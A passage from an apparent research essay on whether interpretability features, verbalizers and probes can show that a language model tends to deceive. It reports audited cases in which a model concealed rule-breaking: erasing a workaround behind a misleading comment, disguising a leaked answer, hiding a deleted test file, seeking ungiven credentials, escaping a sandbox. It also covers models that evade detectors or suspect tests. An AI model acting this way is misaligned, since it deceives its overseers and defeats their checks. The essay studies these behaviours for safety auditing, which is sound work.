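The third row is the most important because it concerns the model's behavior and doesn't depend on a label. Researchers would ask the plain question in many new conversations, with no story or role, and check that the model still represents the pool as closed. They would do this before and after training the model on stories about dishonest receptionists, and run the same test on a copy trained on equally long stories about honest ones. If only the first copy began to mislead guests, they could turn down the features that had become stronger in it and see whether the honest answers came back. They would also have to vary the circumstances, because the model in *Story Imprinting* misled only users who had insulted it, and a test with only polite users would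 have missed this.

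## Concealment signals found in audits of Claude models

In most of the experiments so far, researchers told a model to deceive, trained it to, or changed its activations. Anthropic's *System Card* (April 2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks, also covers episodes in which the model broke a rule and hid the violation without any such intervention. Mythos Preview was Anthropic's most capable model at the time, and only selected partners had access to it, for defensive cybersecurity work.

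### Two cover-ups

Anthropic analyzed early versions of Mythos Preview using a sparse autoencoder trained on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. It also used an *activation verbalizer*, a language model trained to describe a single activation in words.

Anthropic examined two cover-ups in detail, both from its staff's use of Claude Code, a programming tool. In the first, the model lacked permission to edit some files, so it built a workaround designed to erase itself afterwards. It called the approach "sneaky" while planning it, but wrote in a code comment that the erasure would keep later file comparisons clean. Features for backdoors and malware were active during the planning. Features for strategic manipulation were active during the clean-up, and one for concealed or deceptive actions was active as the model wrote the line that triggered the workaround. The verbalizer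 described the clean-up as a "cleanup to avoid detection".

In the second episode, the model wasn't supposed to read certain database records because they contained the answer to its task. While fixing an unrelated problem, it wrote a search that was too broad and returned the answer. The model submitted the answer without saying how it got it. It also widened the margin of error to make the estimate look less suspicious, and wrote in its reasoning that the margin should look "tight but not implausibly tight". No worrying features were active when it wrote the search, which suggests it found the answer by accident. Once the answer appeared, features for cheating and for having privileged information became strongly active, followed by features for avoiding suspicion and for manipulation.

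The readings are most useful in the first episode, where the comment gave an innocent reason for the erasure but the readings suggest a different one. If the model represented the innocent reason as false, the comment was a lie. In the second episode, the written reasoning had already revealed the concealment, and features for avoiding suspicion may also have been responding to the model's own words about looking plausible. But the transcript still provides a useful comparison, because the features became active only after the accident, in the same session and on the same task.

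Cover-ups were rare, at below 0.001% of interactions in internal testing according to the newsletter writer kenhuangus, and Anthropic hasn't seen them in the final version. Anthropic writes in its risk report that it doesn't believe Mythos Preview has dangerous coherent goals, but that it has seen the model take misaligned actions to complete tasks. Both cover-ups fit that description. The model also didn't hide everything it did wrong. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* mentions an early version that escaped a restricted environment and then posted how it had done so on public websites.

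Anthropic tested whether assistant training had made misconduct more likely. It cut off transcripts just before misconduct occurred and had both the fully trained model and a model trained only to predict text continue them. Deception and concealment were modestly less common in the fully trained model, but cheating on tasks was more common. The comparison is imperfect because the transcripts came from trained models and may have contained hints of misconduct that the text-prediction model continued.

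### Secrecy features without a secret

In another session, a safety filter stopped the model from writing a risky setting into a script. The model agreed with the filter, then planned to leave the setting out and add a comment telling the user to include it when starting the script. As it wrote this comment, features for evasion, secrecy and policy violations were active, although the text mentioned none of these. This is good evidence that these features don't just detect vocabulary, while there was a serious worry that those in Claude 3 Sonnet and Qwen did.

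However, the model was telling the user exactly what to do, and the verbalizer described the plan as a legitimate solution. Anthropic concludes that the features tracked the model getting around a check, not a belief that doing so was wrong. So a secrecy feature can be active even when the model is hiding nothing from its user.

Anthropic found similar cases when it monitored transcripts from the model's training. A "strategic manipulation" feature was active while the model searched for files about how its work would be scored. Such a search is a bad sign during a test, but it doesn't mislead anyone. In another case, the model had been asked to delete some files, but a bug had left it without a deletion tool, so it emptied them instead. A feature for guilt and shame was active when it did this, although emptying the files was a valid solution to the task.

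In one session, an early version of the model searched for login credentials it hadn't been given while a feature for unsafe and risky code was active. When steering weakened this feature, the model did the task by ordinary means. Strengthening the feature also reduced the search for credentials, because the model stopped, called the task unsafe and refused. In some other settings, a moderate increase made misconduct more common, while a larger increase made it less common.

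Anthropic's explanation is that such features represent both an act and its bad connotation, so weak steering evokes the act and strong steering triggers a refusal. The ten emotion directions closest to the risky-code feature were all unpleasant, such as "hateful" and "disgusted", which fits this explanation, although even the closest had a cosine similarity of only 0.13. Similarly, turning up the internal-conflict feature in Claude 3 Sonnet made a false answer honest. Strong activation of a misconduct feature may therefore come before either the misconduct or a refusal. Anthropic doesn't describe steering the concealment features in the two cover-ups, so it is unclear whether those features helped cause the cover-ups.

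### How often the features fire in harmless work

Anthropic picked the cover-ups because something had gone wrong, then looked at which features were active. This is a sensible way to investigate an incident but a poor way to find out what a feature means. In Claude 3 Sonnet, up to 300 features were active on an average token, and a coding session contains thousands of tokens, so a researcher who already knows that the model hid something will probably find a few features with labels that fit. The evidence would be stronger if the same features were rarely active in similar sessions where the model hid nothing.

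Anthropic's analysis doesn't report that rate, and it mostly describes the strength of the features in words, such as "activated strongly". For emotion and personality directions, it did compare the steps before a destructive action with the steps before a harmless one in similar transcripts, so the same test should be feasible for concealment.

The closest thing to a rate is Anthropic's monitoring threshold. Anthropic chose features for concepts such as deception, reward hacking and distress, and recorded each feature's highest value in each sampled transcript. It flagged a transcript if that value was in the 99th percentile of a calibration set. Claude then sorted the flagged transcripts into groups, and the pipeline discarded groups in which the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction about it. People reviewed the most worrying of the remaining groups. The need to discard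 some groups shows that the features in Mythos Preview, like those in older models, respond to stories and to talk about other people's conduct.

A 99th-percentile threshold flags about 1% of the calibration set for every feature, whatever the transcripts contain. Suppose that one interaction in 100,000 contains a cover-up, that a feature passes the threshold in every cover-up, and that it also passes in 1% of harmless interactions. The share of flags that are real is then

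1 / (1 + 0.01 × 99,999) ≈ 0.1%

or about a thousand false alarms for each cover-up. For half of the flags to be real, the feature could pass the threshold in only about one harmless interaction in 100,000. Monitoring several features adds more false alarms. With 20 unrelated features, 18% of harmless transcripts would pass at least one threshold. This is acceptable for choosing which transcripts people should read, and Anthropic did find real problems this way. But a flag on its own says very little about whether the model concealed anything.

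Anthropic was also examining its own model. It chose the features, wrote or approved the labels and decided which transcripts to publish. Publishing unflattering episodes counts in its favour, but outsiders can't check them without access to the model's activations.

### From an activation to a sentence and back

In May, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, explained how Anthropic trains its verbalizers. A *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) does the same job as a sparse autoencoder, but its middle step is a piece of text instead of a list of feature strengths. It consists of two modified copies of the model under study:

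1. The verbalizer receives a fixed instruction in which the activation h takes the place of one token, and writes a few short paragraphs describing it.
2. The reconstructor, which has only the layers up to the one that h came from, reads this text and nothing else, and produces an estimate ĥ of the original activation.

Training reduces the average of ‖h − ĥ‖², with all activations scaled to length 1. The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

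FVE = 1 − (average ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the mean activation. If activations have an average squared distance of 0.5 from their mean, and of 0.15 from their reconstructions, the FVE is 0.7. The finished NLAs reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary error correction, and the verbalizer by reinforcement learning that rewards texts leading to good reconstructions. A text can score well without being true or even readable. Because the two copies could develop a private code, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, which suggests that the ordinary meaning of the words carries most of the information.

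The text is readable because of an earlier training stage. The researchers asked Claude Opus 4.5 to read passages and write what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of each, then trained both copies on these summaries. They admit that the wording of this request is leading and introduces unknown biases. A verbalizer first trained on invented accounts of a model's thoughts may keep describing thoughts even where the activation contains only a topic.

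### How reliable the sentences are

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that verbalizers made false claims about the model's input text at what they call a substantial rate, and that this rate stayed about the same throughout training. For a passage about Korean historical records, for example, a verbalizer named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Claims about general themes were more often right than claims about details, and claims that recurred on several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true.

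These checks work only for claims about the text. When a verbalizer reports that a model wants to avoid detection, there is no known answer to check the report against, so the researchers compared some of the verbalizer's claims with other evidence.

In one case, a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 to compute a sum with a tool that was rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The verbalizer's text referred to deception only on the token where the model gave its answer. Read alone, that reference could easily have led someone to report a planned lie, but the researchers concluded only that the model had noticed the mismatch. Attribution graphs supported this conclusion, because features for "ends with 91" were active while the model was still reading the question, and they influenced the answer more than the tool's result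 did.

In one episode from the training of Mythos Preview, the model had to do a task without macros, which are small programs inside a document. It used one anyway and added a line to its code stating that it hadn't. Its written text never mentioned a grader, but on several tokens the verbalizer described the line as a way to fool one. In another episode, the model deleted a test file and then reported success without mentioning the deletion. The verbalizer referred to grading on about 10% of the tokens. A feature for self-aware rule-breaking was active during the deletion, but Anthropic found no feature for grading and suspects that its sparse autoencoder was too small to have learned one. The prompt for this task mentioned rewards, so the verbalizer may partly have been repeating it.

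Anthropic didn't test whether thoughts about a grader influenced either episode. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried something similar with Opus 4.6 in an artificial setting. A user asked for a random odd number, while the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers took the verbalizer's text for one token of the formula and changed "rewarded" to "penalized". They ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference Δ between the two results to the activation on that token:

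h′ = h + α‖h‖ · Δ / ‖Δ‖

Odd answers became more common, and the increase was larger than with a random direction. The edit didn't put the words "odd" or "even" anywhere new in the text, so it seems to have changed what the model represented about the reward and not just which word it favoured. The result is fragile, though, because the model's preference for even numbers depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce that preference through Anthropic's public interface.

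The method also did well on the model organism that Marks and colleagues had trained to please reward models and hide that it was doing so. AI agents that could question the model and read the verbalizer's descriptions of its activations found the root cause without seeing its training data. Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help. But the researchers had built the NLA from a copy of the organism, so the verbalizer's own weights also contained the hidden information. When its descriptions mentioned the biases of reward models, that information could have come from those weights instead of the activation. Feeding it activations from an ordinary model would help to distinguish the two sources. An NLA trained on a later layer mentioned individual biases but not reward models. The researchers had also widened the scoring rules to give credit for evidence from inside the model, which earlier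 rules had undervalued.

### Suspecting a test is not deceiving anyone

Verbalizer outputs often indicate that a model thinks it is being tested, even though its answer doesn't mention this. Discussions of Mythos Preview present these findings alongside its cover-ups, but leaving such a belief unmentioned isn't necessarily concealment. A student who guesses that a phone call is a drill, handles it properly and doesn't mention the guess hasn't deceived anyone. The model would be concealing something only if someone had asked about its belief, or if it behaved well because it expected to be watched.

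In automated tests of Mythos Preview's behavior, 7.6% of its turns showed some awareness of being tested, mostly unspoken, and another 9.4% were ambiguous. In one case, the model refused to help buy weapons-grade uranium and wrote about the danger of nuclear proliferation, while the verbalizer's output described a safety evaluation. The model could have been sincerely concerned about proliferation and also have believed it was being tested.

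In 465 Claude Code transcripts of ordinary work, with about 2,700 turns, Anthropic found that the verbalizer's text indicated awareness of being tested in seven turns, or 0.3%. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found it in 2 of 50 Claude Code transcripts from Opus 4.6, and both were conversations about designing tests. They found that these reports became rarer when they rewrote test questions to sound more natural. The reports also became more common when they steered the model towards thinking it was being tested, and less common when they steered it away. The evidence for unspoken suspicion is therefore better than the evidence for concealment, because the researchers varied the presumed cause and measured how often the signal appears in ordinary work.

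A good test result is weaker evidence of good behavior if the model suspects it is being tested. When Anthropic suppressed internal directions related to being tested in an early version of Mythos Preview, the model cooperated with harmful requests somewhat more often. Deception rose only slightly, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for it.

### Later Claude models

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.7 describes the same monitoring procedure, again with features for deception, reward hacking and awareness of being tested. For Claude Mythos 5, released in June, Anthropic reported low levels of misaligned behavior, including deception, similar to those of Opus 4.8. That result comes from an automated assessment of the model's behavior, so it isn't evidence about the model's features.

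For Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which are the same model with different safeguards, the clearest published numbers are also about behavior. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports a test with more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment that the model isn't supposed to leave. Most of the tasks could be solved only by leaving it. The table gives the share of scenarios in which each model used files or credentials from outside:

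| Model | Share of scenarios |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

This is a large improvement in following the rules, but the test doesn't measure whether a model that broke out went on to hide it. The 5.2 models said they suspected a test more often than any other recent Claude model, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behavior in real use harder to predict. Some of the improvement could come from models recognizing the test. thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the system card, adds that the new model is better at acting covertly, though not by enough to change Anthropic's view that the risk is low.

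According to Help Net Security, Anthropic now relies on interpretability together with monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts and outside testing. Combining these methods seems right, because interpretability readings can point reviewers to a transcript but can't establish what the model was doing.

Outside researchers can test the method, but not the Mythos Preview findings. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their training code and NLAs for several open models, and Neuronpedia hosts these and has since added others. After the first stage of training, the NLA for Gemma 3 27B took another day and a half on 16 high-end chips, which raised its FVE from 0.38 to 0.71. Chalnev independently developed a very similar method at about the same time, which is some evidence that the technique works outside Anthropic. To replicate the concealment findings, researchers would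 need an open model that sometimes hides its own misconduct without being told to, and many sessions in which that model had nothing to hide.

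## When a feature's activity is evidence of a disposition

Someone who learns that a model has active deception features could easily conclude that the model tends to deceive. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues distinguished knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying. A tendency to lie is a further step, because a model could lie once in a strange test and never in ordinary use. To get from the features to the tendency, the argument needs at least five premises:

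1. The model has features that represent deception.
2. Some of these features are active while the model answers users.
3. When they are active during an answer, that answer is usually deceptive.
4. The deceit is the model's own, and not part of a role that the user knows about.
5. The model would deceive again in other conversations, without anyone prompting it to.

### Having the features and using them

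Many models satisfy the first premise, allowing for some wrong labels, but this is almost worthless as evidence. How much a piece of evidence should change someone's mind depends on a ratio:

odds after = odds before × P(evidence | the model tends to deceive) / P(evidence | it doesn't)

A model that never deceived anyone would still need to represent deception to explain the plot of *Othello* or warn a user about a scam. Researchers are therefore almost certain to find deception features whether or not a model is disposed to deceive, so finding them barely changes the odds that it is. Templeton and colleagues similarly write that the existence of these features alone shouldn't change anyone's view of how dangerous models are, but that it is a reason to study when the features activate.

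A feature's activity during an answer is only slightly better evidence of a disposition. An honest assistant's deception features could be active while it summarises a fraud trial, and in Mythos Preview secrecy features were active while the model told the user exactly what to do. Steering experiments can show that a model is able to lie, which is necessary for a tendency to lie but not sufficient, since most people are able to lie.

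### How many alarms are real

As with the monitoring of Mythos Preview, the share of real alarms depends partly on how often the model deceives. Suppose that 1% of a model's replies are deceptive, and that a feature is active on 80% of those and 5% of the rest. The table shows what happens in 10,000 replies, and what happens if the users ask for so much fiction that the false-alarm rate rises to 20%:

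| | Deceptive replies | Other replies | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| All replies | 100 | 9,900 | |
| Feature active, 5% false alarms | 80 | 495 | 80 / 575 ≈ 14% |
| Feature active, 20% false alarms | 80 | 1,980 | 80 / 2,060 ≈ 4% |

With a false-alarm rate of 5%, an alarm raises the probability of deceit from 1% to 14%, because the feature is 16 times as likely to be active on a deceptive reply as on another one. But six out of seven alarms are still false, and the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.8% for half of them to be correct.

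Balanced accuracy, the main measure that Cooney and colleagues use, doesn't reflect how rare lies are, because it gives lies and honest answers equal weight. The feature in the 5% case has a balanced accuracy of 87.5%, and 94% of its alarms would be correct in a test set that pairs every lie with an honest answer. A feature can therefore score well in a paper even if most of its alarms would be false in use, where lies may be rarer.

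It's also hard to work out a model's tendency from the total number of alarms. If a share *p* of replies is deceptive, the share that triggers an alarm is

a = 0.80p + 0.05(1 − p), so p = (a − 0.05) / 0.75

In the example, *a* is 5.75%, and the formula correctly gives 1% for *p*. But a completely honest model would produce just as many alarms if 5% of its conversations were fiction and the false-alarm rate on those conversations was 20%. Someone who compared the two models by their alarms would think they were equally deceptive.

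### When the feature stays silent

In the 5% case, the feature is inactive on 9,425 replies, and 20 of these (0.2%) are deceptive. That is down from 1% of all replies, so inactivity is somewhat reassuring. If the feature were active on only 10% of the deceptive replies, more like the features that were inactive during most of the party-game lies, it would miss 90 of them. About 0.95% of the replies on which it was inactive would then be deceptive, almost the same as the 1% among all replies.

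Even if a feature stays inactive over many replies, the model may still be deceiving, because a detector's misses are unlikely to be independent. If they were independent, a feature that missed 20% of lies would miss ten in a row only about once in 10 million times. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, found that some open models reliably deceive with misleading statements that aren't false, and a detector of false statements could miss all of these. Training can also teach a model to evade a particular detector. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) includes a model organism that does this, and recommends using its own detector only as one signal among several.

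### What would support the inference

A feature's activity is good evidence of a tendency to deceive only if the feature meets several conditions. It must be active when the model itself deceives. For the hotel assistant that knows the pool is closed, the feature must be active when the assistant tells a guest that the pool is open, not only when it reads a complaint about a lying receptionist. The feature must also be inactive when the assistant writes a story about such a receptionist or truthfully explains how booking scams work. Otherwise, the false-alarm rate will depend on what users ask about.

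Changing the feature should change deceit and little else. A feature can be evidence of deceit without causing it, just as a thermometer can reveal a fever without causing it, but a feature that merely accompanies deceit in the test may stop doing so elsewhere. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) give the example of an investor whose uncle's stock tips are always wrong. The investor can forecast prices accurately by reversing the tips, but the uncle doesn't believe those forecasts, since he buys shares according to his own predictions. Similarly, a probe can extract accurate information that the model doesn't use. They therefore adopt three conditions from the philosopher Harding for a pattern of activations to represent something: the pattern carries information about it, the model uses the pattern, and the pattern can be wrong.

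Under the causal condition, turning down a deception feature should make the assistant admit the closure without changing what it tells guests about breakfast times. The toxic-persona feature in GPT-4o comes close to meeting this condition for harmful advice, but not for lying.

The result should then hold in settings that weren't used to choose the feature, such as a car sale or a coding task in another language.

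Finally, the deceit has to recur without prompting, and only the model's behavior can establish this. If researchers ask a plain question 300 times and get no deceptive answer, they can be about 95% confident that the rate of deception in that situation is below 1%. But an average rate across situations doesn't show when a model deceives. A hotel's model that deceives in 1% of its replies might do so at random, or it might have a different disposition and deceive every guest who asks for a refund and nobody else.

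### Knowing what the model believes

The detection and false-alarm rates above are made up. To measure them for a real feature, researchers need replies already known to be deceptive or honest. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack such examples. They focus on strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to cause a false belief in order to accomplish something. Labelling a reply as strategic deception therefore requires a claim about the model's beliefs and goals.

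Smith and colleagues compare the problem with deception in animals. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play misleads its owner, but it may just have learned that whining opens the door. A poker player bluffs because of what she expects her opponent to think. One way to tell these cases apart is to see what happens when the target is sceptical. If the dog keeps whining at an owner who clearly doesn't believe it, the whining is more likely to be a habit. They think a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably more like the dog, although a benchmark could easily count its answers as lies.

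Roleplay causes a similar problem. In one benchmark prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro is a secret service agent, and the president asks about a security breach. The model assures him that the documents are safe, but also describes its own rigid posture and steady voice, as a novelist would. This reply would count as dishonest under the benchmark. Smith and colleagues doubt that the model "believes" it is in the situation, partly because it almost always went back to being Gemini when they told it to stop roleplaying.

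A prompt can also change what a model believes. When a system prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, the researchers found it very hard to talk the model out of this, whereas telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen didn't have that effect. They conclude that "I am Qwen" was probably a sincere mistake, even though it contradicted what the model says elsewhere. Yet researchers often treat such contradictions as lies. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) uses a dataset that counts a reply as a lie if a prompt told the model to deceive and the model then got something wrong that it otherwise gets right. This assumes that the model believes the same thing under both prompts.

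Bad labels can make the wrong detector look better. Suppose a test set has 100 examples labeled as lies, but in 40 of them the model is only playing a role. A perfect lie detector would flag 60, while a detector of deceitful characters would flag all 100.

Levinstein and Herrmann found that probes can fail even on plain facts, which are much easier to label. They rebuilt an earlier probe on Meta's LLaMA 30B and trained the probe on true and false statements about subjects such as animals and cities. Depending on the layer, it correctly classified 81% to 83% of new scientific statements, but only 37% to 41% of negated ones such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", which is worse than guessing. Adding the original scientific statements and some negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated scientific statements to only 53% to 60%.

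They also tested a method that needs no labels. It trains a probe on pairs made up of a statement and its negation, and minimises

loss = (1 − p⁺ − p⁻)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

where p⁺ and p⁻ are the probabilities that the probe gives to the two sentences. The first term pushes these to add up to 1, and the second pushes the probe to commit itself. At the model's last layer, the probe gave plain statements an average of 0.968 and negated ones 0.035. A pair with exactly these values has a loss of about 0.001, which is nearly perfect, but the probe was right only 55% of the time. It had learned to detect the word "not".

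Later researchers have dealt with negation by including it in the training data. Levinstein and Herrmann's more general objection is harder to answer. Researchers can train and test a probe only on statements they know to be true or false, and a probe for "true and commonly believed" would do as well on those statements as a probe for truth. The probe for commonly believed truths would fail when the model had accurate information that most people lack, which is when a lie detector would be most useful.

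In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) found that existing probes had learned this kind of substitute. In one test, the model had to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets. The correct answer, "(13)", broke the formatting rule, while the wrong answer, "[11]", followed it. On Llama 3.3 70B, every earlier probe but one scored between 0.03 and 0.39 on such questions, where 0.5 is chance, and the exception gave reversed results elsewhere. The probes were mostly measuring whether the model followed instructions, so they could flag a truthful answer as a lie if it broke them.

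One of several replies to these objections is to design better training data. Von Klinski and colleagues trained a new probe partly on prompts that order the model to give the wrong answer, which separates truth from obedience, and the probe passed all their tests. They still expect to find other confounders, because the did-you-lie probe from Cooney and colleagues did almost perfectly on three such tests with Gemma 4 but failed badly when the model was playing a character.

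Cooney and colleagues reply by checking whether a model acts on its supposed belief elsewhere. Their model organisms that deliberately do badly at mathematics reasoned about doing so on 94% of new questions. Those that assume a user's gender acted on that assumption in 78% of new situations with one base model and 60% with another. But the researchers concede that the method is circular. Showing that a model believes the opposite of what it says is already a kind of lie detection, so their test can include only lies that somebody can detect in some setting. They find it plausible that detectors will help auditors as one tool among many, but think auditors are far from being able to use them to be 95% sure that a model doesn't believe it has a certain goal.

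Smith and colleagues accept written reasoning as a sound source of labels for current models, though a detector that passes a test based on those labels might recognize only deceit that the model has put into words. They are more optimistic about agents, because an agent's actions can contradict what it tells people. If the hotel assistant cancels the order for pool towels because of the repairs and then tells a guest that the pool is open, it's hard to argue that it had forgotten the pool was closed. This seems the most promising way to tell lies from mistakes, but it works only for lies about something the agent also has to act on.

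### Whose disposition it is

Even a recurring, well-labelled pattern of deceit might belong to a character the model is playing rather than to the model itself. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, argue that a chatbot is "role-play all the way down", with no authentic voice underneath. In their example, a chatbot playing 20 questions says it has thought of an object but hasn't necessarily picked one. If the user asks for the object and then regenerates the answer, the chatbot will sometimes name a different one that also fits its earlier replies. They argue that the model keeps many possible characters open in the same way and narrows them down as the conversation goes on. On this view, the characters can lie, but the underlying model can't literally deceive anyone because it has no beliefs or intentions of its own.

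This view helps explain why a single line can so easily turn an assistant into a flat-earther, and why so many deception features respond to fiction. But Shanahan and colleagues were writing mainly about models before fine-tuning, and they concede that the difference between playing an agent and being one starts to seem moot once the roleplay has real effects. Some philosophers also reject the claim that models can't have beliefs. Levinstein and Herrmann argue that keeping track of what is true could help a model predict text, so whether models have beliefs is an empirical question. Goldstein and Levinstein reject the argument that models can't represent the world because they are trained only to predict the next word.

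Dispositions of characters can also add up to a disposition of the whole system:

P(deceit) = Σ P(character) × P(deceit | character)

Suppose a chatbot plays its usual assistant character in 98% of ordinary conversations and deceives in 0.1% of those. In the other 2%, it drifts into a character that deceives 30% of the time. Overall, it deceives in about 0.7% of conversations, and the rare character accounts for 86% of those cases. A company that deploys the chatbot is responsible for both characters, but it needs to know which one is deceiving users, because the remedy may be to prevent the drift rather than make the assistant more honest.

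Others treat the default assistant as stable enough to have beliefs and dispositions. Von Klinski and colleagues define a lie as a statement that contradicts what the default assistant consistently says when it has no reason to lie, which they check by asking each question five times. By this definition, a model playing a flat-earther lies when it says the earth is flat. They grant that such statements aren't clear cases of deception, but justify the definition by the effect on users, who read the same falsehood either way. That argument is fair when a company has assigned the character in a hidden prompt, but much weaker when the user asked for the flat-earther.

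Their experiments give this position some support. They collected answers from models playing 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a medieval physician and a citizen from Orwell's *1984*, along with the default assistant's correct answers. Most earlier probes separated the two sets well, but could have done so just by detecting the prompt that assigned the character. When the researchers put both answers after that prompt, the did-you-lie probe fell from an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.33 on Llama 3.3 70B, while their own probe stayed at 0.98. So the model still carried information that distinguished the assistant's answer from the character's, even under the character's prompt.

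That information may not be the assistant's belief. The researchers discarded every question that the default assistant got wrong, so the assistant's view always matched the truth, and their probe could be tracking either one. Testing the probe on questions that the assistant consistently gets wrong would distinguish the two. The stability of the default character also matters, since models can drift away from it in long conversations, and one model organism's goal depended on whether the user was paying.

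A third position is that researchers don't need to settle these questions if they can predict what the model will do. Smith and colleagues suggest in a footnote that researchers could measure whether a model behaves differently when it's more obvious that someone is testing it, or flag false statements whatever the model believes. They say this wouldn't strictly be deception detection but might be more fruitful. Their own view of belief is close to this position, since they hold that a system has a belief to the extent that attributing one helps predict its behavior.

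Attributing intentions to a model is most useful for predicting what it will do in untested situations. Two hotel assistants might both tell the truth in every test, one because it always does and the other because it suspects that the guests are testers. Their records would be identical, so predicting that the second will mislead a real guest requires a claim about what it expects and wants. Someone who avoids such claims could reply that sufficiently realistic tests would reveal the difference, and Smith and colleagues agree that beliefs and intentions are ultimately grounded in what a system would do under other conditions.

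A feature can be judged in the same way, without a theory of belief. Researchers would first use only the model's past behavior and the type of request to predict which new conversations will leave users with false beliefs about something that can be checked, such as whether a pool is open. They would then add the feature's activity and see whether the predictions improved. If they didn't, the feature would not be evidence of a tendency to deceive, either in the model or in a character it plays.
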